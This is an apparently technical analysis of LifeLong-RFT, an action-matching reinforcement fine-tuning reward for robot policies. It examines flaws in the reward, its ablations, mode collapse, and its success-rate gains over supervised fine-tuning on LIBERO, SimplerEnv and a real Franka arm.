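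The exponential makes the pose score most sensitive to error near the reference. On FAST's scale of roughly −1 to 1, a pose error of 0.1 reduces the exponential from 1 to 0.61, while increasing the error from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces it only from 0.08 to 0.05. A policy far from the operator's motion therefore gains little reward from getting somewhat closer, at least until GRPO rescales the differences within the group.

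### A worked score

Suppose the operator's chunk takes ten tokens, and the policy gets eight of them right. The decoded motion has a pose error of 0.05 at every step, and the gripper state is always correct. Then

$$R_{\text{token}}=\tfrac{8}{10}=0.8,\qquad R_{\text{traj}}=0.8\,e^{-0.25}+0.2=0.823,$$

$$R=0.7\times 0.8+0.3\times 0.823+0.1\times 1=0.907.$$

More than half of this total (0.56) comes from the tokens, and about a quarter (0.247) comes from the motion.

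An average error of 0.05 across the six pose numbers can mean that each is off by 0.05, or that the height alone is off by 0.3 and the rest are exact. Both actions get the same score, but the second is more likely to miss the banana.

The token score also doesn't measure how far a wrong token is from the recorded one. In the earlier example of a hand slowing down as it nears the banana, the vertical commands were −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2 and 0. FAST's single-dataset experiments multiply the cosine coefficients by 10 before rounding, which turns these commands into the integers −9, −6, 0, −1 and 0. The first integer sets the average command. If the policy predicts −8 instead of −9, every command shifts upwards by about 0.045, which hardly changes the descent. If it predicts 0, every command shifts upwards by about 0.40, and the hand goes down and comes back up to where it started.

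Suppose that either mistake changes just one of the ten tokens and leaves the rest of the motion exact. Both chunks then have a token score of 0.9. Their trajectory scores are 0.97 and 0.77, but after weighting, the total rewards differ by only 0.06, while a single matching token adds 0.07. The chunk that ends no closer to the banana than it began loses less reward for its motion than for its mismatched token.

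Some later tokenizers are designed to tie tokens more closely to motion. *ActionPiece* trains its tokenizer to preserve physical order and measures whether neighbouring codes decode to neighbouring motions. This might make a policy's mistakes milder, but a reward based on exact equality would still give no credit for a near miss.

### Inserting one token

Matching by position has a more serious problem when the sequence shifts. Suppose the reference is A B C D E F G H I J, where each letter is a different token, and the policy proposes A X B C D E F G H I J. The proposal contains all ten reference tokens in the right order. But the program compares X with B, B with C, C with D and so on, so only A matches and the agreement is 1/11, or 0.09.

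The effect of inserting X on the motion depends on how FAST+ decodes the sequence. Every token stands for one or more integers, and a chunk of five steps in seven dimensions needs exactly 35 integers. If the reference tokens give 35, inserting X gives at least 36. According to *ActionCodec2* (2026), the official FAST decoder then stops because the integers don't fit the required shape, and the robot stays still for the length of the chunk. LifeLong-RFT gives such a chunk a total reward of 0 and never compares its tokens with the reference.

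One published variant of the FAST code, *fast-norm-2s-1e-1-bc_z / fast_processor.py*, has a less strict decoder that cuts off surplus integers and fills in missing ones with zeros. With that decoder, the chunk containing X would count as valid, and the format reward would check almost nothing.

With the strict decoder, a shifted sequence can still be valid if the number of integers stays the same. Suppose X stands for a single 0 near the start, and the run of zeros at the end of the chunk is one zero shorter. The chunk still has 35 integers, but every integer in between has moved by one place. FAST lists the lowest-frequency coefficient of each dimension first, so the number that should have lowered the hand now controls its rotation. The low token score is appropriate here because the motion is wrong.

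The motion can also stay exactly the same. The short tokens that byte-pair encoding merges into longer ones remain in the vocabulary. If B stands for the pair "−6, 0", the policy can write −6 and 0 as two separate tokens instead. The decoder recovers the same 35 integers and therefore the same motion as the operator's, but the sequence now has eleven tokens, and everything after A is one place late. The total reward is

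$$0.7\times\tfrac{1}{11}+0.3\times 1+0.1\times 1=0.464.$$

A chunk whose motion exactly matches the operator's therefore receives about half the reward of the worked example, whose pose was off by 0.05 throughout. If both were in the same group, GRPO would favour the less accurate one.

A policy trained on the tokenizer's output has mostly seen B as a single token, so it probably doesn't split B often. A small error in the motion may be a more common cause of such shifts. If the policy predicts "−5, 0" instead of "−6, 0", and "−5, 0" was too rare to get its own token, one token again becomes two. The total is then 0.456, although the pose error never exceeds about 0.01. Liu and colleagues don't report how often these shifts occur.

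| Proposed chunk | Token score | Trajectory score | Format score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.100 |
| 8 of 10 tokens match, pose error 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.823 | 1 | 0.907 |
| Same motion, but one token written as two | 0.091 | 1 | 1 | 0.464 |
| One integer off by one, which splits a token | 0.091 | 0.975 | 1 | 0.456 |
| One token inserted, nothing removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

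An alignment that allows insertions, like the one spelling checkers use, would avoid most of this problem. It would give ten matches out of eleven in the first example. The trajectory score already avoids the problem because it compares the motion after decoding.

### How an invalid chunk affects its group

The format reward seems the least important of the three parts, since a chunk that fails the format check already gets nothing for tokens or motion. If all eight chunks are valid, each gets the same extra 0.1, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. The format reward only makes a difference in groups that contain both valid and invalid chunks.

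In those groups, one invalid chunk can make GRPO reinforce chunks it would otherwise suppress. Suppose four chunks score 0.95 and four score 0.85. The mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the better four get an advantage of +1 and the worse four get −1. If one of the worse four is invalid and scores 0 instead, the mean drops to 0.79 and the standard deviation rises to 0.30. The invalid chunk then gets −2.61, the advantage of the best four falls to +0.51, and the advantage of the three at 0.85 rises to +0.19.

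Early in training, the policy may therefore mostly learn to write valid tokens, and only later learn which valid chunks are closer to the operator's. Some tokenizers avoid this problem. *ActionPiece* describes one, OAT, whose tokens are fully decodable, so every chunk would get the same format reward.

### Removing one part at a time

Liu and colleagues tested each part by training without it on LIBERO, with 500 attempts per suite. All figures are success rates in percent.

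| Training | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 99.2 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 89.0 | 95.6 |
| Without token consistency | 97.0 | 96.4 | 92.2 | 85.6 | 92.8 |
| Without format compliance | 98.0 | 96.2 | 93.2 | 84.6 | 93.0 |
| Without trajectory alignment | 8.0 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| SFT baseline | 97.5 | 96.4 | 91.0 | 82.4 | 91.8 |

Token consistency has the largest weight in the reward, but the policy does fairly well without it. With only trajectory alignment and format compliance, it reaches 92.8%, one point above SFT. In the VLA-RFT experiments, a reward based only on action distance added a similar 1.1 points, though to a different starting policy. Adding token consistency to the other two terms brings another 2.8 points, so it seems to help when another term is already guiding the motion.

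Format compliance adds 2.6 points, a surprisingly large gain for a term that usually cancels out. With 2,000 attempts per row, differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance in the attempts alone. But two training runs with identical settings can end at different success rates, and the results include only one figure per setting. I therefore treat the collapse without trajectory alignment as solid and the two smaller effects as less certain.

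### Why token agreement alone fails

Without trajectory alignment, the policy is rewarded almost entirely for matching tokens, and it fails more than 95% of the time. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* presents this as proof that trajectory alignment is critical but doesn't explain why the policy fails so often.

The tokens can't be the problem, because they contain everything needed to reproduce the operator's motion, and a perfect token score would mean a perfect trajectory score. SFT trains on only these tokens and reaches 91.8%. But SFT gives the policy the correct token at every position, whereas the token reward gives one number for a whole chunk the policy generated. If the policy never generates a chunk with many matches, it never learns what the correct tokens are.

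In a further experiment on LIBERO-Goal, Liu and colleagues varied the weight of the token score and gave the remainder to trajectory alignment. Token weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 worked about equally well. Success was still 90.0% at a token weight of 0.9, but fell to 2.4% without trajectory alignment. A weight of 0.1 on trajectory alignment is evidently enough to prevent the collapse.

GRPO's rescaling could explain this, though that is conjecture. Suppose all eight chunks are valid and none matches a single reference token. With token and format scores alone, their rewards are equal, so the group provides no training signal. If trajectory alignment has any weight, the chunks closest to the operator's motion score slightly higher, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into full-sized advantages. A weight of 0.1 then works as well as 0.3. As the motion improves, more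 tokens match, and the token score becomes useful too.

The starting policy fits this explanation. The results list LifeLong-RFT as reinforcement fine-tuning alone, and several other methods as SFT followed by reinforcement fine-tuning. If NORA-Long had no earlier SFT on LIBERO, its first proposals probably matched few reference tokens, and the 4.7% would mean the policy never learned the tasks rather than that it lost the skill.

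The policy may also have learned to match the wrong tokens. The token score counts every position equally, although the early tokens describe the overall movement and the later ones mostly add detail. A policy could therefore earn reward by matching common later tokens while getting the direction of the movement wrong. That would be reward misspecification, which is a different problem from the lack of signal when a group has no matches.

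The token score during the failed run would help distinguish these explanations. If it stayed near zero, the policy had too little to learn from. If it rose while the robot kept failing, the policy was learning to match tokens that didn't matter. Liu and colleagues plot the scores over time on LIBERO-Goal, but only for training with all three parts, where token consistency and trajectory alignment both rise steadily.

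## What an action-matching reward asks of the policy

A proposed action chunk is easy to score against one recorded chunk, but operators don't always act alike. If some steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, a policy could go each way as often as the operators do, always take the more common side, or steer between the two and hit the obstacle. The way the reward measures closeness determines which of these policies scores best.

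### Each chunk is a separate problem

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action also affects later rewards. If the hand approaches a banana at a poor angle, the cost may appear only when the grasp fails. The policy therefore maximises a total over the whole attempt,

$$J_{\text{attempt}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where each observation depends on the actions before it. LifeLong-RFT instead maximises

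$$J_{\text{match}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid o,\ell)}\big[R(a,a^*)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations and $a^*$ is the reference chunk. The next recorded frame doesn't depend on the proposal, so every chunk is a complete problem with one decision and one reward, which researchers call a *contextual bandit*.

One-step problems are easier to learn because training doesn't have to divide credit for a shared outcome reward among many actions. But the policy can't learn to trade a slightly closer match now for an easier grasp later. Two action chunks with the same error earn the same reward, even if one leaves the hand where the next chunk could correct the error and the other knocks the banana off the table.

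### The policy's actions at the operator's observations

*Towards Long-Lived Robots* calls LifeLong-RFT on-policy, meaning that the policy learns from samples of its own current behaviour. The actions are sampled from the current policy, but the observations come from the demonstrations. If the policy proposes a chunk of actions that drifts left, the next recorded frame still shows the hand where the operator moved it.

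Text generation has a similar problem, called *exposure bias*. During SFT, a language model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but when it writes on its own, it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) addressed this by having the model generate sequences from its own words during training and rewarding their similarity to a reference. The paper used BLEU or ROUGE-2 as the reward, both of which count the short runs of words a text shares with a reference, and trained the model with REINFORCE, an early policy gradient algorithm.

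Within a chunk, LifeLong-RFT conditions each token on the policy's own earlier tokens. It returns to the recording for each new chunk, so exposure bias remains and training never includes the errors that build up over an attempt.

This matters for the paper's argument that on-policy learning causes less forgetting, which is based on findings from language models. A language model receives a fixed prompt and writes everything after it. The robot equivalent would be a whole attempt, in which the policy acts on the results of its own movements. The findings therefore apply more clearly to single chunks than to complete attempts.

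### The best action under each objective

Suppose operators facing a given observation choose action $a$ with probability $p(a)$. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so each frame usually has only one recorded action. But a network responds similarly to similar frames, so it is still trained on a mixture of actions. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (2026) shows such mixtures in navigation, where demonstrations that start from similar states take different paths around obstacles. Their current actions form separate groups in some cases and overlap in others.

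SFT minimises the cross-entropy, which equals

$$-\sum_a p(a)\log\pi(a)=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi).$$

Only the last term depends on the policy, and it is zero when $\pi=p$. With enough data and a flexible enough network, SFT therefore produces a policy that chooses each action as often as the operators did.

With a reward, the best policy is usually different. The average reward of action $a$, over all the operators it might be compared with, is

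$$S(a)=\sum_{a^*}p(a^*)\,R(a,a^*).$$

The policy's expected reward is $\sum_a\pi(a)S(a)$, a weighted average of the values $S(a)$. It can't exceed the largest of them, so the policy does best by always choosing the action with the highest $S(a)$. Unless several actions tie for the highest value, any randomness lowers the expected reward.

The formula for $R$ determines which action that is. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) reviews how the best forecast similarly depends on the error measure. The best forecast is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error. If the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, $S(a)$ equals $p(a)$, so $S(a)$ is highest for the most common action.

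LifeLong-RFT's pose score is based on $e^{-5d}$, where $d$ is the distance from the reference. In one dimension, for recorded actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ with frequencies $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the average score is

$$S(a)=\sum_i p_i\,e^{-5|a-a_i|}.$$

Between two neighbouring recorded actions, every term in this sum is convex, so the sum is too. A convex curve is highest at one end of an interval, which here is a recorded action. Outside the range of recorded actions, every term falls with distance. The best choice is therefore always an action that some operator took.

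The action with the highest expected reward need not be the most common one. Suppose 40% of operators choose −1, and 20% each choose 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Under exact matching, −1 scores highest. Under $e^{-5d}$, where $d$ is the distance from the recorded action, −1 scores 0.40, but 1.0 scores 0.44 because 0.9 and 1.1 are close enough to contribute. If all the recorded actions lie well within 0.2 of one another, $e^{-5d}$ is close to $1-5d$, and the best choice is the median.

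With several dimensions, the best action can combine parts of different demonstrations. Suppose three equally common chunks each differ from a shared motion by 0.3 in a different one of six pose numbers. Copying any one of them earns an average of 0.738 under the exponential reward, while the shared motion itself, which appears in no demonstration, earns 0.779. The reward effectively favors the majority value of each number, which is sensible for small deviations but could also combine parts of two incompatible grasps.

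Position-by-position token matching has the same property. If the recorded sequences are DBC, AEC and ABF, the highest-scoring sequence is ABC, which is not one of them, as long as it decodes. ABC matches two tokens in three on average, compared with five in nine for any of the recorded sequences.

### Passing an obstacle

Suppose an obstacle stands in the robot's path, and 60% of operators pass it on the left (−1) and 40% on the right (+1). The mean action is

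$$0.6\times(-1)+0.4\times(+1)=-0.2,$$

which sends the robot into the obstacle.

| Objective | Best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (SFT on tokens) | Left 60% of the time, right 40% | Passes on either side |
| Squared error | Always −0.2 | Hits the obstacle |
| Absolute error | Always −1 | Passes on the left |
| Exact match | Always −1 | Passes on the left |
| $e^{-5d}$ | Always −1 | Passes on the left |

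Under exact matching, a policy that always goes left earns an average reward of 0.60. A policy that copies the operators' 60/40 split earns $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$, because it matches the operator's choice less often. The exponential reward gives these two policies almost the same values, but gives only 0.012 to a policy that always takes the operators' average action, −0.2.

Absolute error avoids the obstacle here only because one side has a majority. Suppose 40% of operators go left, 40% go right and 20% lift the hand over the obstacle. The median sideways movement is zero and the median height is low, so absolute error also leads straight into the obstacle. The exponential still favours one of the two sides.

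Averaging the demonstrated actions can make a policy fail. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) tested a robot on pushing a block around an obstacle, using 100 demonstrations split evenly between left and right. Standard imitation by regression pushed the block forward into the obstacle and failed all 20 trials. Two methods that choose actions by learned estimates of their results succeeded in 95% and 90% of trials. *ABC* (2022) found the same averaging in a toy data set with actions clustered around −1 and +1, where imitation predicted −0.07.

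Action matching with an exponential or exact-match reward avoids this failure, but so does ordinary SFT on tokens, so the reward has this advantage only over regression. LifeLong-RFT's baseline is token SFT, so avoiding harmful averages probably doesn't explain its gains. Continuous policies that generate actions from noise avoid the failure only partly. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a smooth map from noise to actions can't give substantial probability to many widely separated options. The map must either change sharply between options or give some probability to the actions in between, which here would hit the obstacle.

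A policy that always goes left loses a valid alternative. Left scores higher only because more operators chose it, whereas a success check would give both routes the same reward. If something later blocks the left side, the policy will have no attempts on the right to reinforce.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how such alternatives disappear during training. For idealised gradient ascent on a one-step problem, they derive

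$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{left}}}{\pi_{\text{right}}}=\pi_{\text{left}}A_{\text{left}}-\pi_{\text{right}}A_{\text{right}},$$

where $A$ is the reward minus the policy's average reward. With average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the right-hand side equals $0.4\,\pi_{\text{left}}\pi_{\text{right}}$. It is positive whenever both routes have some probability, so left gains even if the policy starts out mostly going right.

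A success check also favors the more common of two successful routes while some attempts still fail, because that route gets larger updates. But the advantages shrink as failures become rare, whereas under action matching the gap between 0.6 and 0.4 remains.

### SFT as a reward for exact matches

SFT and exact matching both reward the operator's action, yet one copies the 60/40 split and the other always goes left. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, identify the difference by writing the SFT update as a policy gradient:

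$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[a=a^*]}{\pi_\theta(a)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\right].$$

The average over the policy's own actions contains a factor $\pi_\theta(a)$, which cancels the denominator, and only the term for $a^*$ remains. SFT is therefore equivalent to reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward in which each match counts $1/\pi_\theta(a)$ times. Without that weight, the update is

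$$\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a^*)=\pi_\theta(a^*)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*).$$

In the obstacle example, the weight makes a match on the right count for more as the policy goes right less often. The pushes toward left and right balance when the policy goes left 60% of the time. Without the weight, the policy keeps shifting toward the more common action.

The weight also affects how quickly a policy learns unfamiliar actions. If the policy gives the operator's chunk a probability of 1%, the SFT update is 100 times as strong as the unweighted one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation narrows this gap, but a group of eight samples misses the operator's chunk 92% of the time and then provides no exact-match signal. An action-matching reward therefore needs to give credit for near misses. This fits the collapse of LifeLong-RFT when Liu and colleagues removed trajectory alignment.

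Wu and colleagues see the weight as a defect because a recorded answer with low probability under the model can cause a very large update. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, cancels the weight by multiplying each token's SFT loss by the model's probability of that token. On five mathematics benchmarks, it raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 15.92% to 31.58%, while SFT raised it to 18.01%.

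Sinha and colleagues instead recommend keeping the policy from settling on one outcome by dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. The policy then chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards. With rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, this restores the 60/40 split, so for exact matching the correction reproduces what SFT already does.

In a test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region, while the corrected version reached all four. The difference was much smaller on a four-dimensional grid. The correction estimates probabilities by counting repeated outcomes in a group, which would be hard with robot action chunks. Eight long chunks will often all be different, so each would have a frequency of one in eight and the correction would change nothing. It would need a way to recognise when different chunks follow the same route.

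The two recommendations suit different tasks. A mathematics benchmark gives credit for the right answer however the model reaches it, so losing other solutions does little harm. Losing them also does little harm to a robot that needs only one reliable route, but it is a problem if the robot may later need another.

### How much the KL penalty preserves

The KL penalty can keep some probability on the right-hand route. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof that the policy with the highest reward after the penalty is

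$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{S(a)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference policy has learned the operators' 60/40 split. The odds of going left are then $1.5\,e^{0.2/\beta}$.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Probability of going left |
|---|---|
| Very large | 60% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.001, as in LifeLong-RFT | Practically 100% |

These figures probably understate the effect in GRPO, since dividing by the standard deviation widens the gap between the two rewards. At LifeLong-RFT's setting, the penalty would do almost nothing to preserve the less common route if training ran until the policy stopped changing. Training usually stops earlier, so a real policy may take that route more often.

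This sharpening is useful where operators agree. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that when rewards are 0 or 1, repeated GRPO updates with a KL penalty converge to a higher success probability than the reference policy's. With exact matching, success means that the policy's action matches the recorded one.

A success check doesn't reward a route for being popular, so combining it with the penalty should in theory keep both routes. Left and right earn the same reward, so the exponential factor is the same for both, and the split stays at 60/40 while failures become rarer. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that when a network can't represent this ideal distribution, a small $\beta$ can still push it towards a few valid outputs.

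### Does action matching preserve the best policy?

Engineers often add a small reward to guide a policy towards a larger one. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can teach the policy behaviour they didn't intend. Klassen's lecture slides on reward shaping (2016) describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles near the start.

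Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a condition under which such additions are safe. If a designer adds

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the original reward, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, every policy that was optimal before remains optimal, and no new policy becomes optimal. Robo-Dopamine's corrected progress reward has this form. The theorem holds because the addition lowers the long-term value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so their ranking doesn't change. The condition is also necessary in general, since for any other addition there is some environment in which it changes the best policy.

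Action matching doesn't meet this condition. If the hand is pressing against the table, a command to move down one centimetre and a command to move down two both leave it where it is. The two commands have the same $s$ and $s'$, so a potential-based bonus must be the same for both, but an action-matching reward is higher for whichever command is closer to the operator's.

Adding such a reward to a success check can therefore change which behavior earns the most. Suppose the operator took a detour of ten chunks to reach the banana, and a direct route takes six. If success earns 1 and each matching chunk earns another 1, a robot that repeats the detour earns 11, while one that takes the direct route earns only 1 if none of its chunks match.

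LifeLong-RFT has no success check, so action matching is the entire reward. If that reward were potential-based, the policy would learn nothing from it. The next state in the recording is the same whatever the policy proposes, so $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ would be equal for all eight chunks in a group, and GRPO would give each an advantage of zero.

An action-matching reward can still lead to the right behaviour in a particular task. Ng and colleagues note that their condition is necessary only if nothing further is assumed about the environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. If the recorded action is always the best one available, matching it is the best policy at the recorded observations. This guarantee depends on the quality of the demonstrations, whereas Ng and colleagues' theorem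 holds for any $\Phi$, even a poor estimate of progress.

### Matching an expert's steps in language models

In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) apply almost the same design to mathematics. They use the language model DeepSeek R1 as the expert and split its solutions into steps. A smaller model sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, writes its own reasoning, and then proposes the next step. They train this model with GRPO, rewarding the proposed step for its similarity to the expert's. As in LifeLong-RFT, the model chooses its own action but continues from a state that the expert produced.

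The similarity score is $2M/T$, where $M$ is the number of matching elements and $T$ is the combined length of the two sequences. A program finds the matches by taking the longest block that both sequences share, then searching to its left and right for more. This solves the shifting problem in LifeLong-RFT's token score. The ten-token sequence with an X inserted would score 20/21, or 0.95, instead of 0.09.

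Deng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 difficult problems. Its average score on competition mathematics was 24.6 before training. SFT on the expert's full reasoning lowered it to 16.6, and reinforcement learning from final answers left it at 24.5. The paper reports 27.6 for step matching, although the seven scores it lists average 26.9.

Much of this gain depended on a filter that drops groups whose rewards are nearly equal. Without it, the average was 24.7, almost the same as before training, probably because GRPO's rescaling magnifies trivial differences in similarity.

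Deng and colleagues also tried scoring whole solutions for similarity, so that the model always continued from its own steps. That variant averaged 25.9, slightly below step matching. Using the expert's earlier steps therefore did little harm in this experiment, though a gap of one or two points on such small benchmarks is weak evidence. The best result, 28.3, came from step matching followed by reinforcement learning from final answers. This suggests that action matching may work best as preparation for training with an outcome reward, which on a robot would again require rollouts.

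The method gives the model more freedom than LifeLong-RFT gives a robot, because the reward ignores the reasoning before each step. But a valid step still scores poorly if it doesn't resemble the expert's.

Comparing an answer with several references would reduce this problem. *BLEUBERI* (2025), which uses BLEU as a GRPO reward for following instructions, measured how well BLEU agrees with human preferences using different numbers of reference answers. A robot reward could similarly compare a chunk with every demonstrated action for a situation and count only the closest:

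$$R(a)=\max_i\,e^{-5d(a,a_i)}.$$

In the obstacle example, left and right would then both earn 1, however many operators chose each, and −0.2 would earn 0.018. The references are hard to collect, though. Several people can answer the same written question, but a robot recording contains only one action per frame, so a program would have to decide which frames from other recordings show the same situation. For navigation, *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* avoids this by computing a reference action for each passage between obstacles from geometry alone, but grasping has no such simple list of options.

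## Does action matching by reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning?

LifeLong-RFT beat SFT of the same model in every average that *Towards Long-Lived Robots* reports. Its lead is usually a few points when the policy learns all its tasks together, and about 20 points when it learns them one after another from few demonstrations. It is hard to tell whether the reward causes this lead, because the two methods differ in several other ways.

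### Training on all tasks at once

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on NORA-Long in simulation and on a real Franka arm. For LIBERO, they trained one policy per suite on all ten of its tasks. For SimplerEnv, they used two large collections of real recordings, BridgeData V2 for the WidowX arm and Fractal for the Google robot. For the Franka arm, they used 170 demonstrations of four tasks: putting a banana on a plate, putting bread in a toaster, pulling open a drawer, and hanging a Chinese knot (a decorative knotted cord) on a hook.

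| Test | SFT | LifeLong-RFT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, average of four suites | 91.8% | 95.6% | 3.8 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 65.5% | 69.0% | 3.5 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 74.7% | 79.1% | 4.4 |
| Real Franka arm | 78.8% | 87.5% | 8.7 |

The LIBERO result is the firmest of these. Failures fell by nearly half, from 8.2% to 4.4%, mostly on the Goal and Long suites. With 500 attempts per suite, chance in the attempts alone gives the gain a 95% margin of about ±1.5 points. The baseline's 97.5% success rate on LIBERO-Object would require 487.5 successes in 500 attempts, so it probably comes from a different number of attempts or an average of several tests.

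The SimplerEnv gains are harder to judge. Liu and colleagues report 24 trials per task, so every success rate should be a multiple of about 4.2%, but many aren't, such as the 60.3% for stacking blocks. If each task did have 24 trials, the gain across the WidowX arm's four tasks would be about three more successes in 96 trials.

On the Franka arm, the policies made 20 attempts at each task, and the percentages convert exactly into counts. SFT succeeded 17, 15, 19 and 12 times, and LifeLong-RFT 18, 17, 20 and 15 times. That is 63 successes against 70, each out of 80. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference is

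$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7875\times0.2125}{80}+\frac{0.875\times0.125}{80}}\approx 0.059,$$

or 5.9 points. The 95% interval for the gain therefore runs from about −3 to +20 points. LifeLong-RFT did better on all four tasks, which is encouraging, but seven extra successes could still be luck.

SFT alone also brought a different model, OpenVLA-OFT, to an average of 95.4% on LIBERO, close to the best figure. Its 91.1% on LIBERO-Long is higher than LifeLong-RFT's 89.0%. The comparison therefore supports action matching as a way to improve NORA-Long, but doesn't show that SFT has reached its limit.

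### Learning tasks one after another

A deployed robot may have to learn new tasks. To test this, Liu and colleagues first trained the policy on six tasks from a LIBERO suite, with 50 demonstrations each. They then added the other four tasks one at a time, with 10 demonstrations each. Each time they added a task, they also replayed five demonstrations of each earlier task.

They report three metrics. Let $s_{k,k}$ be the success rate on task $k$ just after the policy has learned it, and $s_{q,k}$ the success rate on the same task after it has gone on to learn task $q$. For $K$ tasks learned in sequence,

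$$\text{FWT}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{k,k},$$

$$\text{NBT}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{1}{K-k}\sum_{q=k+1}^{K}\big(s_{k,k}-s_{q,k}\big),$$

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K-k+1}\sum_{q=k}^{K}s_{q,k}.$$

FWT (forward transfer) is the average success rate on each task just after the policy learns it. NBT (negative backward transfer) is the average drop in success rate since then, so lower is better. AUC (area under the success rate curve) averages each task's success rate over all tests from the time the policy learned it. The policy learns the six base tasks together, so each of them has four later tests.

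For example, LifeLong-RFT succeeded on the ninth LIBERO-Goal task 100% of the time just after learning it, and 86% of the time after learning the tenth. That task contributes 100 to FWT, 14 to NBT and 93 to AUC, before averaging. The success rate on the seventh task rose from 72% to an average of 80% as the policy learned other tasks, so its NBT is −8.

| Test | FWT: SFT | FWT: LifeLong-RFT | NBT: SFT | NBT: LifeLong-RFT | AUC: SFT | AUC: LifeLong-RFT |
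|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 84.8 | 96.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 79.7 | 94.8 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 82.8 | 94.0 | 14.0 | 3.7 | 71.7 | 91.2 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 72.8 | 92.4 | 25.2 | 3.1 | 54.4 | 90.3 |
| LIBERO-Long | 61.0 | 74.2 | 17.3 | 12.8 | 47.3 | 64.5 |
| Real Franka arm | 56.3 | 80.0 | 18.3 | 6.1 | 44.2 | 75.9 |

The paper's abstract advertises a 22% gain in average success rate over SFT. This is the average difference in AUC over the four LIBERO suites:

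$$\frac{15.1+19.5+35.9+17.2}{4}=21.9\text{ points}.$$

LIBERO-Goal contributes a large share of it, and the other three suites average 17.3 points.

Reduced forgetting accounts for about 8 points of this 22-point gain, and higher success just after learning accounts for the other 14. If a policy forgot nothing, its AUC would equal its FWT, so the gap between them shows how much forgetting lowered AUC. This gap averages 12.1 points for SFT and 4.0 for LifeLong-RFT.

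FWT mixes easy and hard cases, because six of its ten tasks are base tasks with 50 demonstrations each. On LIBERO-Goal, LifeLong-RFT averaged 89% on the four new tasks. Liu and colleagues don't report this figure for SFT. But if SFT learned the base tasks as well as it learned all ten together (91.0%), it would average only about 46% on the new tasks. Most of the difference between LifeLong-RFT and SFT on this suite may therefore come from learning with ten demonstrations.

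LifeLong-RFT did much worse on long tasks. Its success rates on the four new LIBERO-Long tasks were 36%, 82%, 34% and 58% just after the policy learned each one, and the rate on the third fell to 18% after the policy learned the last.

LifeLong-RFT also outperformed SFT with a second model, RoboBrain-X0, where its average AUC was 17 points higher. On the Franka arm, the FWT figures correspond to 64 successes in 80 attempts for LifeLong-RFT and 45 in 80 for SFT, a difference too large to explain by chance variation between attempts. This is stronger real-robot evidence than the comparison with all tasks trained together.

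Forgetting under SFT also varies between models. On LIBERO-Goal, SFT had an NBT of 25.2 with NORA-Long, 13.8 with OpenVLA-OFT and 5.8 with the original OpenVLA. Some of NORA-Long's forgetting may therefore come from the model or the training settings.

### How few demonstrations are enough

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations for one new task in each suite, after training on the six base tasks. When putting orange juice in a basket, LifeLong-RFT succeeded every time after 5 demonstrations, while SFT reached 98% after 50. On a task with a black bowl, LifeLong-RFT needed 5 demonstrations to match SFT with 50, and reached 100% with 10. With all 50 demonstrations, it still beat SFT by 30 points at putting a wine bottle on a rack.

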